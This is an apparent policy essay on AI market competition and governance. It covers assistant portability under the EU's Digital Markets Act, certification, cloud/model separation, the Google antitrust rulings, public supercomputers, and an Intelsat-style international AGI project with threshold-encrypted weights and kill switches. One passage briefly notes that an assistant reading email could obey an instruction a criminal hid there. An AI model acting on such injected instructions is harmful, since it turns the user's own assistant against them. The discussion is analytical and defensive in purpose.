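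A switching service could help with the accounts and permissions. In the United Kingdom, a customer can switch banks just by asking the new one, which moves their regular payments within seven working days. An AI version might let Elena approve the move once. Each service would then issue a new key, and the old assistant would pass on her permissions in an agreed format. She would then need about 8 hours to switch, all of it for her preferences.

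Access rules can also reduce how much she has to move. The Android decision will let a new assistant read data that apps store on her phone, if she and the apps allow it. She could also keep the old assistant while she tries the new one on a few tasks and lets it learn gradually.

### Would outside agents be safe?

Google said the Android decision could undermine "vital privacy and security guardrails". Apple has gone further and withheld its new Siri AI from users in the EU. Apple says the DMA would require it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", and that regulators rejected its proposal for a safer go-between. The Commission replies that Apple failed to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead (MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026)). Outsiders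 can't easily judge which account is fairer.

An assistant that can read messages and operate other apps could obey an instruction that a criminal has hidden in an email. Gemini could make the same mistake, but opening the system lets in more assistants, some from less careful developers. For five of the most sensitive features, the Commission therefore lets Google admit only developers that meet privacy and security standards. Users must also consent, although many people agree to such requests without reading them.

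Certification could become another way to exclude competitors, much as AT&T's protective adapter did after Carterfone. The Commission has tried to prevent this by involving independent bodies in the certification, barring Google from adding commercial conditions, and requiring each decision within four weeks. The draft terms, which Google must publish by February 2027, will give a first indication of how easily a small developer could qualify.

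### Who can afford to comply?

Rules can also favour the companies they are meant to restrain. If registering and certifying an agent cost $200,000 a year, a company with 10 million users would pay 2 cents per user, and a start-up with 5,000 users would pay $40. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found a similar effect after the EU's data protection law came into force in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent, and the supplier market had become 17 per cent more concentrated because sites tended to keep the largest suppliers. By the end of the year, the number of suppliers that websites used had recovered.

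Legislators can limit this problem by placing the most expensive duties on large companies, as the DMA does. Warner's draft does this for the interface, but apparently not for the duties on agents. The law could also require less of a start-up whose agent only compares prices, since it would probably pose less risk than one whose agent can spend money.

### Is it too early?

ICLE warns that regulators could damage a market that is already competitive. It reports that ChatGPT received about 86 per cent of the world's chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025 but only 65 per cent in January 2026. Meta's assistant had less than 1 per cent of the market that month, even though Meta had built it into WhatsApp. ICLE concludes that large companies can't easily extend their dominance to AI, and that stopping them from combining AI with their other products could protect the leaders in AI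 from competition. An American judge, Amit Mehta, used similar reasoning when he declined to ban Google from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser.

Meta's low share is good evidence that bundling doesn't guarantee success, although that figure predates the release of Muse. ChatGPT's decline shows that competitors can win traffic, but it doesn't show how easily people can leave an assistant they have used for years.

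Von Thun accepts that the market for agents is still competitive but thinks a few companies could soon dominate it. He also thinks regulators in the past waited to act until a few firms had already taken control. He runs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, a campaign group that wants the Commission to update the DMA regularly for AI. Neither he nor ICLE can show how long this competition will last.

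ICLE's argument is strongest against bans on combining products, because a regulator has to predict which combinations will harm competition. It is weaker against portability, which would make it easier for customers to choose the newcomers that ICLE expects to keep the market competitive. Portability rules can still go wrong if they set technical details too early, since a 2026 format for agents' memories might not suit the agents of 2028. The Commission avoided some of this risk on Android by requiring equal access to the features without prescribing exactly how Google must provide it.

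## Would separation, public ownership or shared control work better?

Access and portability rules make it easier to deal with a hub's operator or to leave it, but the operator still owns the hub and profits from favouring itself. Governments can also change who owns or governs the hub by making the operator sell part of its business, building a public alternative, or giving the hub's users a vote on its decisions.

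### Separating the cloud from the models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent machines to AI developers and also compete with them. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, proposes to end this conflict of interest. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models (including their data and the means of accessing them) and applications. A structural separation rule would bar cloud providers from selling models or applications.

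The article's precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railways from carrying goods made by companies they had a stake in. But in 1909 the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly and let railways continue carrying coal from companies whose shares they owned. An AI version of the Act would need to specify whether Amazon and Google could keep their stakes in Anthropic.

Suppose a cloud company earns $10 by renting machines to a competing assistant. If that assistant takes enough customers from the company's own to lose it $15, the company gains by refusing. Without its own assistant, it would earn the $10. Separating the two businesses therefore removes a reason to shut competitors out, but the cloud company could still overcharge customers or turn away those it disliked. Narechania and Sitaraman would add duties to accept all customers, publish prices and charge everyone the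 same. They consider separation easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator can see which businesses a company is in without examining every contract.

Separation can also raise prices. Suppose an assistant costs nothing to run and would attract 100 − p customers at a price of p dollars. A company that owned the only cloud and the only assistant would charge $50 and have 50 customers. If separate companies owned them, the cloud company would charge the assistant's developer $50 per customer, and the developer would add $25. The price would be $75, and only 25 people would buy. Competition between assistants would push the developer's $25 towards zero. AI developers compete strongly at the moment, so this objection to separating cloud companies from models is weaker than it would be with only one developer.

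Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is still needed even with open-weight models, because people who use these models still need chips and usually a cloud. Their argument is most convincing for the largest models and training runs. But some open-weight models have more than 20 providers, so a customer who only wants to run one of those has plenty of alternatives to the big three.

### Why a judge refused to break up Google

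Narechania and Sitaraman want legislators to set rules in advance because antitrust cases are slow and hard to win. The American case against Google's search engine supports both points. It began in October 2020. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to make its search engine the default. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser at once, and possibly its Android operating system if competition hadn't recovered after five years.

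Mehta refused both requests in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). He gave several reasons for leaving Chrome with Google:

- A break-up requires stronger proof that illegal conduct caused the monopoly. Google had also kept its lead lawfully, by having the best search engine.
- About 20 per cent of American searches come through Chrome's default setting, but Google hadn't used its ownership of Chrome to break the law.
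- More than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only market the case covered.
- Courts mostly use break-ups to undo mergers, and Google had built Chrome itself. The browser relies on Google's engineers, security and data systems, so Mehta feared that a sale would leave users with a worse product.

The break-up might also have achieved less than a rule about conduct. The government's own economist estimated that selling Chrome would move 7 per cent of the market to competitors, while banning Google's payments for default status could move 31 per cent. Mehta found the second estimate too speculative. He also rejected the payment ban, because Google had paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021 and some depended on the money. Many partners would probably have kept Google as the default, at least at first, and Google would have saved the fees.

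Instead, he banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. The judgment lasts six years.

These rules took effect on 3 February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that by late May Google had not been required to hand over any data. A technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and which companies qualified. Google wants AI companies such as OpenAI excluded. In November the committee told the court that Google could feasibly supply these companies with search results, according to Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026).

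Google has appealed against the whole ruling, and the government has asked the appeals court to reconsider the payment ban (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026). The court will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the case began (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). Mehta has said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition doesn't recover (MLex). Meanwhile, a judge in Virginia has ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but declined to break it up (Koenig, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*, 2026).

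Neither decision shows that separating cloud businesses from AI models would fail. A judge has to fit the remedy to a proven offence, whereas Congress could separate the two without proving that anyone broke the law. But Congress would face the practical problem that worried Mehta. Google's AI laboratory and cloud business share chips and data centres, so separating them could be as messy as selling Chrome. Amazon could sell its shares in Anthropic much more easily.

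### Public machines and public models

A public option is a service that a government offers alongside private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest one for cloud computing, which would give customers an alternative if private companies raised their prices. Kapoor and colleagues also want broad public access to computing power, so that people can build agents that don't depend on a platform.

A public programme can strengthen the companies it was meant to compete with. Narechania and Sitaraman point to the National AI Research Resource, an American programme for researchers, whose plans left unclear how much of its computing power would come from commercial clouds. The pilot, which began in January 2024, uses public supercomputers and resources donated by companies. If the government mainly bought computing time from Amazon or Microsoft, researchers would pay less but still depend on the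 same companies.

Switzerland and the European Union have public supercomputers, but these are small by commercial standards. Switzerland's Alps has about 10,750 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to one H100. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1,743,000 H100s at the end of 2025, about 160 times as many. JUPITER, a European machine in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s, or 1.4 per cent of OpenAI's total. Both machines also serve climate researchers, physicists and other scientists. A university can use them instead of a cloud company for a particular project, but they are far too small to hold down commercial prices.

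Public models can reach more people, because any number of people can have a copy. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained a model called Apertus on Alps and released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training it took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is 13 times as many as Covenant-72B, the pooled model trained over the internet, but only about one-eightieth as many as xAI's Grok 4.

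Anyone who has downloaded Apertus can keep using it even if the Swiss government loses interest, as with any open-weight model. Users of a public supercomputer depend much more on the state, because the government, or an agency it appoints, decides who gets time on the machine. It could favour its allies or demand to see what users are doing.

To avoid this, universities, non-profits and the government could own a research cloud as a cooperative, which Narechania and Sitaraman also propose. The users would set the prices and rules and receive any surplus. A cooperative would still have to obey the state it operated in, as SWIFT, a cooperative owned by its member banks, has had to. Its members would also need a fair way to vote.

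### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

Governments have shared control of a worldwide network before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Members put in capital, paid for what they used and shared the returns. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

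Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. But on 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some matters, such as budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

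The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted partners because a shared system would be a political victory over the Soviet Union, and because it expected AT&T to build a system that served only rich countries. The Europeans couldn't yet build a competing system, so they accepted American dominance in exchange for a promise to renegotiate.

The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent regardless of how much the country used the system. COMSAT handed over the management by 1979. Intelsat lost much of its business to domestic and regional satellites, and later to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

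Intelsat's satellites reached every continent by 1969, so shared control didn't make it slow. But by the time the other members gained more influence, the United States had already secured the most important technical choice it wanted, which was to use satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These suited the US military and made ground stations cheaper for developing countries.

### Nine founders and one majority

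Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and members would agree not to train comparable systems outside it.

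The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Forethought wants other countries to have real influence over only a few decisions, partly because it doubts the United States would otherwise join and partly to limit bureaucracy.

The Shapley value, used earlier to divide the gains from a hub, can also measure voting power. Suppose nine members vote yes one at a time, in random order. The member whose vote completes the required majority is decisive. The table shows how often the largest member would be decisive.

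| Votes | Needed to pass | Largest member decisive | Each other member decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has 52%, eight have 6% | More than half | 100% | 0% |
| One has 52%, eight have 6% | Two-thirds | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| One has 40%, eight have 7.5% | More than half | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| All nine have equal votes | More than half | 11.1% | 11.1% |

In the first row, the votes of eight countries never affect the result. Under a two-thirds rule, the largest member needs three others to pass anything, but the others can't pass anything without it. With a 40 per cent cap, like Intelsat's after 1973, seven of the others can overrule the largest member. The calculation treats every order as equally likely, so it doesn't account for allies who always vote together.

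Forethought would require two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, such as deploying a model, publishing its parameters or setting the principles it must follow. Six of the nine founders would also have to agree. Under the draft treaty, investors could buy 23 per cent of the project, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of that and only governments' votes counted, the United States would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. Only the requirement for six founders to agree would then prevent it from making major decisions alone.

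The proposal also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, with permanent terms due by 2045 or five years after the project develops AGI, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members could wait because the United States' lead in satellites was likely to shrink. If AGI gave one country a rapidly growing lead, its partners might have very little left to bargain with after five years.

### Keys that no member holds alone

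Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, its largest member, and voting rules are of little use if that member can take over the machines. Forethought therefore proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's parameters, if technically feasible, so that at least six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.

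Cryptographers have known how to divide a key in this way since the 1970s. Suppose the key is the number 5 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The key can be hidden in a straight line that has a height of 5 at position 0 and rises by 3 at each step. The line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14, and each member receives one. Any two members can draw the line through their points and read its height at position 0. Lines of every slope pass through a single point, so one member can't work out the key. To require six members, a group would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

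This protects a stored model, but a data centre needs the parameters in usable form to run it, and the host country could try to copy them. The kill switches are meant for that situation, but they create another risk. Suppose any of the nine founders could shut everything down alone, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year because of a mistake, a hacker or a political quarrel. The chance of at least one shutdown that year would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. Requiring several founders to act together would make unwarranted shutdowns rarer, but a country that seized the project could then prevent a shutdown by stopping fewer of them from responding.

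### Is one operator safer than many?

Spreading control over AI can also spread the ability to do harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one careless developer. If each of 20 developers had a 1 per cent chance a year of letting a dangerous capability escape, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one escape a year would be about 18 per cent. Inspectors can also watch one project much more closely than 20. If a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it.

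Competition can discourage safety testing, because a developer that delays a model for tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. A project without close rivals could pause without falling behind, and Forethought thinks that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable while AI was rapidly improving itself. Narechania and Sitaraman, who want less concentration, accept that bottlenecks can also be useful. If cloud companies were liable for what their customers did, they would have a strong reason to screen those customers.

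These are good reasons to be cautious about dispersing the most capable systems. But the comparison of 1 per cent with 18 per cent omits the danger that a sole operator would misuse its position. Governments trying to resist it would then have no other supplier of comparable AI to turn to. Forethought hopes that a group of democracies would be safer than a single country, because each member would demand protection against the others. It admits that its choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. Countries that refused to follow the project's rules would lose all AI-related trade with it.

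A joint project might also fail to deliver the safety that justifies it. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that several governments could stop the technology from spreading, and Forethought agrees that security is harder with more countries involved. China would be invited to join, but not as a founder, and might prefer to compete. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought expects this to bring AGI sooner, but accepts that in exchange for more control over it. It supports the idea only tentatively and lists concentration of power among its main worries.

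Dispersing control over most links between AI systems doesn't create this conflict. Letting a shopper move her history to another assistant, or a hospital keep the model it helped to train, doesn't bring anyone closer to a weapon. Separating a cloud company from its AI laboratory changes who owns the laboratory but doesn't necessarily create another one. The conflict is most serious when it comes to training frontier models and releasing their parameters.

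Forethought's draft treaty reflects this by restricting only very large training runs. Members would need approval for any run that used more than 10²⁷ calculations. Apertus used about 160 times fewer, so public and pooled projects of that size could continue without approval. The limit would probably have to fall as developers learned to get more from each calculation, and it would then cover smaller projects too.

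Cloud companies could screen customers and still offer open access if they applied the same published safety conditions to every customer and to their own laboratories. Independent bodies could help decide who meets those conditions, as the Commission wants for assistants on Android.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies, under government regulation, and encouraging people and institutions around the world to buy shares in those companies. It argues that this is more practical than a joint state project, especially if AGI arrives soon. The arrangement would avoid a single state operator and spread the profits more widely. It would spread control much less if the founders kept shares with extra votes, or if most of the new shareholders each owned too little to influence the board.
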